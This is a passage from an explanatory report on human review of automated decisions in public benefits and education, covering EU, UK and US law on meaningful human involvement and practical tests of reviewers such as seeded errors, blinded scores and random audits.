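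Review adds to bias if reviewers correct fewer errors in the group that the system already treats worse, or look harder for problems there. DUO's figures are strong evidence that this can happen, because they cover every grant recipient at two dates five years apart. They don't show how much of the added bias came from prejudice and how much from instructions that counted distance twice. Kentucky's judges also widened a gap, partly because of differences between counties. These two well-documented cases show that review can add to bias, but they don't show that it commonly does.

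If reviewers correct the same share of errors in each group, or almost none, they pass the bias on. DUO's objection procedure is one of the few cases where equal correction has been measured. Much of the direct evidence on reviewers who correct very little comes from the hiring experiments, because researchers chose the bias and could see how much of it reached the final decisions. Inquiries into schemes such as Michigan's have documented many errors that staff missed, but they seldom count them by group. Passing bias on may well be the most common outcome, but agencies rarely collect the figures needed to show it.

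## Checking what the law requires of human review

An agency may have to account for its human reviewers in court even if it has never measured what they do. A legal check covers whether the decision was solely automated, whether human involvement was meaningful, who has to prove this, and what the affected person can demand. The rules differ between the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU and the UK both changed some of theirs in 2026.

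### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Public agencies will usually need such a law.

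In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each output. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

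The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation, because it would not count as having made a decision, and she could not get one from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked.

The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a decision must depend on the score. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the outcome rested on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Dutch student-grant checks would probably not have met that standard, because staff selected only a small share of the high-risk students for a visit. The Dutch court later rejected DUO's evidence because the selection was discriminatory, which is a separate legal question from whether a person was involved.

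It is also less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both produces and uses a score. That agency can explain the whole process, which weakens the Court's argument about a gap in protection. The Court's broad definition of a "decision" still applies.

The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. It also said that the organisation responsible for the data must be able to show that it follows the GDPR's basic principles. An agency that relies on human review should therefore keep evidence of it. An outsider has little chance of supplying it, because only the agency knows what its reviewers opened and for how long.

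Someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about its logic and likely consequences. They can also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. These rights help little if that person only rereads the same records, which is why the South African court's order to accept new evidence on appeal mattered.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early draft by member states appeared to drop that idea. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed their position in October and must next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies in the meantime.

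### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in benefits and education. It covers a narrower range of technology than Article 22 because it applies only to systems that meet its definition of AI. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier say SCHUFA's scoring is unlikely to meet that definition. DUO's fixed points for age, distance and education would probably not meet it either.

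The table gives some of the examples in two European Commission guides, *Essential Services* and *Education and vocational training*.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit; ranking applicants for social housing; flagging possible fraud for a case handler to investigate | Choosing which office handles an application; translating an application; summarising medical reports that a case handler must also review |
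| Education | Assessing applications for admission; grading work that counts towards a final mark; placing students in a course level; monitoring exams | Checking homework for plagiarism; averaging marks to help a teacher decide a final grade; language apps that students choose to use |

In its fraud example, the Commission counts a flag as high-risk even if a person then decides whether there was fraud, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny and delay. A learned model like Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore be covered. Plagiarism checks are not covered because they examine work that students wrote unsupervised, so an AI-writing detector that a university runs on coursework probably wouldn't be either. That seems to be a gap, because a false accusation can harm a student.

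Some of the exemptions also assume that human review works. Software that summarises medical reports is exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. A busy case handler may read only the summary. Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers, the companies that develop the systems, assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, and that the criteria take no account of automation bias. (Systems that profile people can't use these exemptions.)

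These examples do not settle what the law requires. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were still a draft in May 2026 and state that they are not binding.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for areas such as benefits and education, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. High-risk systems covered by EU product law, such as some safety components, have until 2 August 2028.

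Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exemption covers the type and model of a system, not just the copies already sold, so an agency could apparently install an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and not have to comply until August 2030.

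### What the AI Act asks of reviewers and agencies

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
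- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. It has no similar requirement for stopping someone's benefits. For those decisions, Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to override an output, but not that the reviewer examine each one.

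*Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must tell people when they use the system to help make decisions about them. Public authorities must register their use, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Under other articles, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system, and affected people may ask what role it played in a decision.

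Under the July amendments, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but only have to take measures that support this. The amendments also allow many more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help agencies that have trouble testing for proxies, as Rotterdam did, but Orrick notes that the change doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

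### What the automation-bias clause can achieve

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will have much effect as written, for three main reasons.

The clause puts the duty on the provider, but it should fall on the agency, or at least on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the agency controls the workload, the deadlines and who does the reviewing. Some argue that the agency's duty to train and support reviewers should be read to cover automation bias, which is plausible, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

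Awareness is also a weak goal, because a provider could display a warning and do nothing more. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a provider should have to check that its measures work. The experiments with reviewers support their concern, since many people who thought an AI's hiring advice was poor followed it anyway. But if the software constantly warns that its outputs may be wrong, reviewers may start rejecting correct ones, which would harm the agency and the people it decides about.

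Finally, automation bias is hard to prove. One bad decision isn't enough, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so courts will probably rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps. Someone also has to know what the right decision was, and standards for that may differ. Suppose a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's, and an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but the employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law may not use the provider's threshold.

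Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, not just research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement would be best, but legislators are unlikely to require something so costly. Ben Green goes further and proposes making institutions justify relying on human oversight at all. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it left the automation-bias clause unchanged.

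### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after Brexit but has since moved away from the EU's approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets ministers make regulations about what does and doesn't count.

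The answer matters less now, because an organisation can generally make significant decisions automatically as long as it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The law still generally prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, only when they use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Benefit files often contain health data, so the stricter rules could still matter a good deal to DWP.

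In its guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that reviewers' involvement has to be active and not a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it alongside all the available data and other relevant factors. The ICO warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance predates the new Act, but its criteria fit the Act's wording well.

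DWP's Advances model would probably pass this test when staff refuse a request, because they decide without seeing the score. The flag is harder to classify, because it involves no human decision but typically delays an approved claimant by only a day. A claimant with no money might still consider that delay a significant effect.

Other UK laws can apply even when a decision complies with data protection law. Counsel explains that the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for them. A department that lets software decide with little supervision might therefore breach that Act or unlawfully give up its discretion. Claimants are also entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, and public bodies must consider equality when they design a process. DWP would struggle to show that it had considered equality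 if it couldn't explain how its software reached a result.

### The United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions. Federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those about access to government services. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices such as testing before use, impact assessments, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

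These rules still apply when a human signs off on a system's decisions, which is an advantage over Article 22. But the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, and a later administration can replace it, as this administration replaced its predecessor's. It also doesn't directly govern state-run systems such as Michigan's, where people had to rely on the constitutional right to due process.

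State laws vary widely. California's privacy regulations define human involvement most clearly, although they apply to businesses, not public agencies. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology counts as replacing human judgement. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing and education, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

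Illinois has barred employers from discriminatory uses of AI since January 2026. It also requires them to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, but it doesn't guarantee human review. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that includes a right to appeal to a person where technically feasible. Legislators then postponed it to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate its contents, so an assessor should check which version applies. In December 2025, the president also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

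### A reviewer who satisfies the wording

Suppose a benefits office uses a model that recommends which claims to refuse, and an employee, Anna, confirms or changes each recommendation. She has completed a course on the system that included a module on automation bias. Her screen has a warning about over-reliance, an override button and a way to halt the system. The office formally meets the requirements of Articles 14 and 26.

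Anna handles 120 recommended refusals in a seven-hour day, or one every three and a half minutes. Reading a claimant's file takes about 12 minutes. To override a recommendation, she has to write a justification and get her manager's approval. She changed four of her last 1,000 cases.

| What regulators look for | What the office can point to | What would show that the review is real |
|---|---|---|
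| Authority to change the decision | An override button | Overrides that stand without a manager's permission |
| Competence to interpret the output | A training certificate | Anna can explain why the model recommended a particular refusal |
| Attention to all relevant information | Access to the file | Logs showing that she opened the file and had time to read it |
| Active involvement | Her name on every decision | Notes that refer to facts in the case and not just to the score |

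An override rate alone, here four changes in 1,000 cases, can't settle whether the review met the legal requirement. The ICO's warning sensibly applies to reviewers who both agree routinely and can't show that they assessed the case. The review time is stronger evidence against these reviewers than their rate of agreement, because three and a half minutes isn't enough to read a file that takes 12.

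The EDPS suggests, as a precaution and not as a legal interpretation, that such offices treat a system as if it were operating on its own when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers still made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

In the EU, Anna's refusals would probably count as automated decisions under the SCHUFA ruling, because almost every recommendation becomes a refusal. The office would then need a law that authorises them. Complying with the AI Act would not remove that need, since Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation can meet Articles 14 and 26 of the Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In the UK, the same refusals could be lawful without Anna's review, provided they didn't rely on sensitive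 data. But a claimant who objected would be entitled to human intervention, and another three-and-a-half-minute review by Anna would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

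## Choosing safeguards and testing that they work

Anna's office could not show a regulator whether she catches the model's mistakes, though it could show almost anything else. An agency can test a safeguard much as it tests a model, by deciding what the safeguard should achieve and measuring whether it does. Some of these tests are cheap, and one has been routine in English exam marking for years.

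### Evidence before launch

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found none that required testing before launch whether people could supervise the system. Green argues that such policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes a bad system look acceptable and lets its buyers blame frontline staff when it fails. For example, after facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

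Green wants to replace this with *institutional oversight*, under which an agency would have to show in writing that the system suits the decision and that staff can supervise it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick to recruit, and then with the people who will do the job. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system. It would publish all this, and could not use the system until the public or an elected body approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can use only after a public meeting and a council vote.

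One objection is that this delays useful tools. In a randomised trial with 354 economics students, some received feedback drafted by AI, which teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard. They revised their essays better than students who got feedback from people alone (Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026)). Students would have gone without that benefit for every term spent on paperwork. But the trial also produced the kind of evidence Green asks for, and it took only one course.

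The more serious objection is that a delay leaves existing human decisions in place, and nobody has to justify those. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and the city found out only because it was testing a model. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform the process in other ways. That is true, but the agency may also change nothing. A fairer rule would require the agency to test its current decisions the same way it tests the proposed algorithm's.

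Experiments before launch can also mislead, since people behave differently in a short online task than in an office. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that deals with part of this problem. Suppose an office has 40 caseworkers. Ten use the tool throughout, ten never use it, ten start on different dates, and ten start with it and lose it on different dates. On any given day, the office can compare:

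- those who have always had the tool with those who never have, for its total effect
- those who have just started with those who never have, for the effect of first use
- those who have always had it with those who have just started, for the effect of habit
- those who have just lost it with those who never had it, for any loss of skill.

With 40 people, the estimates would be rough, and the model has to stay the same throughout. But a one-day test could not provide the last two comparisons.

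Even a careful agency will miss some harms. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop on two real systems struggled to foresee what would go wrong, and that one said the risks seemed obvious only in hindsight. This is a reason to keep testing a system after launch, regardless of what the agency promised beforehand.

### Judging first, or never seeing the score

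A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the algorithm's score can't anchor that judgement on the score. Green cites two studies in which this step improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. The office can also use these records to compare each reviewer's judgements before and after seeing the score, and check whether similar scores shift judgements more for one group than for another.

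Judging before seeing the score takes time, and a hurried reviewer can enter a token first answer. Reviewers may also disregard the score once they have made up their minds. Child protection teams in Douglas County usually found a reason to discount a score that arrived after their discussion, whereas the Colorado trial that reduced injuries gave teams the score before they deliberated. Judging first is therefore safest where the score adds little to the file. Reviewers may need the score earlier where it summarises records they would not have time to read.

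DWP goes further with its Universal Credit advances model and never shows reviewers the score. It also sends them a mixture of flagged requests and control cases without saying which are which. If reviewers saw only flagged requests, they would soon learn that any case they received was suspicious, and hiding the score would achieve little.

This design also makes reviewers' decisions a more independent check on the model than those of staff who know its score, because reviewers can't refuse a request just because the model flagged it. That makes DWP's claim that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection more credible. It doesn't prove the claim, since reviewers may suspect the same honest people that the model flags.

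The design has drawbacks too. People in the control cases go through a check that nobody had a reason to order, and reviewers who don't know about the model can't report a pattern in its mistakes. How well the blinding works depends on the proportion of control cases, which DWP does not give in its register entry. The department also hasn't published a comparison of reviewers who see the score with reviewers who don't. It could easily run one, and the result would be useful to any agency considering the same design.

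### Warnings, training and second reviewers

Warnings are easy to add, which probably explains their popularity. In the European hiring and lending experiment, the instructions warned professionals that the model might discriminate, but they still followed it as often as others followed the fair model. Training works somewhat better. Green reads the research as showing that training reduces some kinds of automation bias but can't eliminate it.

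The content of the training probably matters. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends exercises based on the system's known failures, which seems more promising than a lecture on cognitive bias. It also recommends reassessing the arrangements for human review whenever the system is updated, because a change in how it works can make earlier training out of date. An office can find out whether a course works by training a random half of its reviewers first and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. (In its register entry for the advances model, DWP put "N/A" under required training.)

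For high-stakes decisions, EDPS wants at least two people to review the case independently. If each catches 60% of errors and they miss different ones, together they catch 84%:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors but miss the same ones, together they still catch only 60%, at twice the cost. Two reviewers who see the same score and the same misleading file will probably catch closer to 60%.

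### Explanations that show a model's bias

A convincing explanation of a model's reasoning can lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer. In an experiment with tutors and members of the public, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people made more mistakes when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none, whether or not the suggestion came with highlighting or written reasons. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label gave the wrong answer 66% of the time.

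Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart showing how biased the model was and against whom. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, to decide whether to grant parole to fictional candidates. The candidates' criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The researchers gave the same histories to Black and white male and female candidates, so neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

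Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a bias chart. The order of these three conditions varied. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated without a real model, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

For each participant, the researchers measured the size of the gap between groups, ignoring its direction. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. The last row shows the calculated gap that chance would produce if participants had no bias and were right 60% of the time.

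| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in refusals by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in accuracy expected from chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than without them. The last row gives a strong reason to doubt this. With 8 decisions, a participant judges only four Black and four white candidates, so one lucky guess moves the gap by 25 points. With 32 decisions, luck matters much less, so the gap would shrink even if the chart did nothing. The researchers say a simulation reassured them about the unequal numbers of decisions, but the gaps they found are close to those expected by chance.

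Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in every condition. The share of refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, but this may not be a real benefit, because the measure seems to have a similar problem. Half the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time must be right about more than half of their refusals overall. The per-person average of 45% is probably that low because some participants refused very few candidates.

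The charts didn't significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder to use. Its usability score fell from 73 out of 100 with plain advice to 65 with the charts. A better test would give every condition the same number of decisions and keep the direction of each gap, so that chance differences cancel out. Until someone runs such a test, agencies have little reason to rely on bias charts.

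Better evidence about explanations may come from schools. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a separate trial registered by the researchers who tested Greek teachers with a wrong mark. They planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and give them no suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short reason. Some of the AI grades would be right and some wrong, which avoids a weakness of the Greek experiment. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) is a further trial that would give 3,000 teachers real student work under different names, either without an AI assistant or with one that was fair or deliberately harsh. The trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but neither registry entry contains results.

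### Planting errors to measure reviewers

After launch, seeded errors are the most direct way to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Exam boards in England use a similar method. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) explains that before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on the right mark and an acceptable margin for each. The board then mixes these "seeds" into each examiner's work. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), seeds typically make up about 5% of the work, and examiners don't know which answers are seeds. A board can stop an examiner whose marking is poor and give the work to someone else.

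Because an agency's reviewers start from a recommendation, the agency would also need to test whether they correct wrong ones. It would attach a wrong recommendation to a case with a known answer and see whether the reviewer changes it. The cases should be old or invented, so that no claimant loses money because of the test.

Suppose an office wants its reviewers to catch 80% of errors and would be alarmed if they caught only 60%. Ten seeded errors are too few to test this reliably. With a pass mark of 8, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 60% would pass 17% of the time, and one whose true rate is 80% would fail 32% of the time. With 50 seeded errors and a pass mark of 36, each of these wrong results would occur only about 5–6% of the time. If 5% of Anna's cases were seeded, she would see six a day, and the test would take nine working days.

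Comparing how well reviewers protect two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates *p* and *q*, the number of seeded errors needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 60% requires a sample of about 80 per group, and detecting one between 80% and 70% requires about 290. An office that pools results from several reviewers will need more, because one careless reviewer can account for many of the misses.

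Testing reviewers with planted mistakes works best when people agree on the right answer. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that physics examiners had a 95% chance of giving the agreed mark for a question, compared with 50% in English. An office could plant only obvious mistakes, such as another person's income in the file, but then it would learn little about whether reviewers notice subtle ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. As in the experiments, the office also has to track how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations.

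### What a 2% override rate reveals

Most offices already record overrides. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 recommendations and override 200, or 2%. Whether that is worrying depends on how many recommendations were wrong.

| Recommendations that were wrong | Number | Most errors reviewers could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100% |
| 2% | 200 | 100% |
| 5% | 500 | 40% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20% |

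If the system's error rate is known, a 2% override rate therefore sets an upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers catch. It sets no useful lower limit, because all 200 overrides could have been mistakes. Similarly, if reviewers override 3% of recommendations in one group and 1% in another, they may be neglecting the second group, or the system may make fewer errors there.

A random audit can estimate what share of the system's errors reviewers catch. Suppose an auditor re-decides a random 400 of the 9,800 accepted recommendations without seeing what the system recommended, and finds that 20, or 5%, were wrong. That suggests about 490 errors got past the reviewers. If the auditor also checks all 200 overrides and finds that 150 corrected an error, the reviewers caught about 150 of 640 errors, or 23%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 17% and 32%,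 which is far too low for a safeguard.

At 12 minutes a file, those 600 checks would take 120 hours, which is manageable for an office of any size. EDPS suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, for example 10%, and including decisions in people's favour as well as those against them. The main weakness is that an auditor may share the reviewers' prejudices or rely on the same bad records. Contacting some of the people affected would help find errors in the records, but it would take more time.

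### Reaching people who do not complain

Appeals correct individual mistakes and bring in facts missing from the file, but they don't catch mistakes that nobody challenges. In 2024, people challenged about 330,000 GCSE, AS and A-level grades in England, and almost 75,000 of those grades changed. In *Exam marking consistency*, Sherwood asks how many other grades would have changed if someone had challenged them. We can't infer that number from the success rate, because people are more likely to challenge a grade that looks wrong.

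An agency can estimate how many wrong decisions its appeals process misses by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 100 succeed. It then reviews 300 of the other 9,500 refusals and finds 30 wrong. That suggests about 950 of the unappealed refusals were wrong, so appeals corrected fewer than one in ten of all wrong refusals. The agency could then look for what the 30 cases have in common and reopen every similar case, without waiting for the claimants to ask. The Dutch government did something similar on a larger scale when it decided to reverse all the student-grant penalties from the old selection process, whether or not the student had objected.

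Appeals also cannot help when there is no decision to appeal against, as when a Universal Credit claimant's advance arrives a day late. In surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, a hypothetical right to appeal to a human official raised trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly (Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025)). People may reasonably care more about getting a correct decision than about being able to appeal a wrong one.

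### Deciding in advance when to stop

These checks are pointless if bad results change nothing. Before launch, an agency should decide which results would make it switch the system off, who can do so, and how staff would do the work without it. The EDPS says reviewers themselves should be able to halt a whole system when they suspect a systematic fault, without risking punishment. The UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, suggests having a fallback, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it will run while developers fix the problem.

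DWP retrains the advances model if its performance drops significantly or an analysis finds disparities between groups. The model's register entry gives no threshold for turning it off. When the 2025 analysis found problems with age and nationality, DWP kept the model running and cited human review as a crucial safeguard. This was defensible because a flag usually delays an approved payment by only a day, but it would be much harder to defend for a system that stops people's benefits.

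A stopping rule has to allow for chance failures. Reviewers who really catch 80% of errors would still fail the 50-error test about one time in 16, and with monthly tests they would have a better than even chance of failing at least once a year. A sensible rule might be to pause the system only after two failed tests in a row, but immediately if an audit finds that the system is cutting off people's income by mistake.

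The rule can fail in a less visible way if there is no fallback. An office that has cut its staff can't return to deciding by hand, and the remaining staff may have lost the skill. EDPS recommends regularly testing how well reviewers decide without the system, which would reveal both problems in time to fix them. Managers may also be tempted to relax the limits once the system misses them, which is more embarrassing if the limits were published beforehand.

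### When not to use a system at all

Green would base the choice on how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If the decision needs judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only where good research shows that it improves their decisions.

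Green also supports banning some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. More accuracy wouldn't answer the objection to mass surveillance, and good reviewers would only make the system look more respectable. Amsterdam's Participation Council made a similar argument when it opposed scoring every welfare applicant to find a small number of frauds. The EDPS takes the more practical position that a system needing frequent human correction to avoid harm is badly designed and should not go live until someone has fixed it.

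The case against such limits is that refusing an algorithm doesn't remove bias or error. People are inconsistent and hard to audit, and Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately and fairly than officials do. A flawed model could still be better than the human process it replaces. When a department has millions of claims to process, checking each one by hand could also leave people without money for months.

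Both arguments depend on facts, some of which an agency can collect. The case for using a system is weak if nobody can establish which of its outputs are right, because then nobody can test the reviewers either. It is also weak if errors are severe and hard to reverse, or if the agency can't afford enough reviewers to read the files. A warning on the screen doesn't fix any of these problems. But if the agency has tested its existing decisions and found them worse than the system's, refusing the system also harms people, and the agency should have to explain that choice as well.

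Public approval may not settle a dispute over an AI system, because the people who approve it are often not the people affected by its mistakes. In the Max Planck surveys, participants chose between waiting for a human official and getting a faster AI decision with a 5–30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients rejected the AI more often than other people did. Those who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Council members voting on a system could easily make the same mistake, so an agency that wants claimants' consent has to ask them directly.
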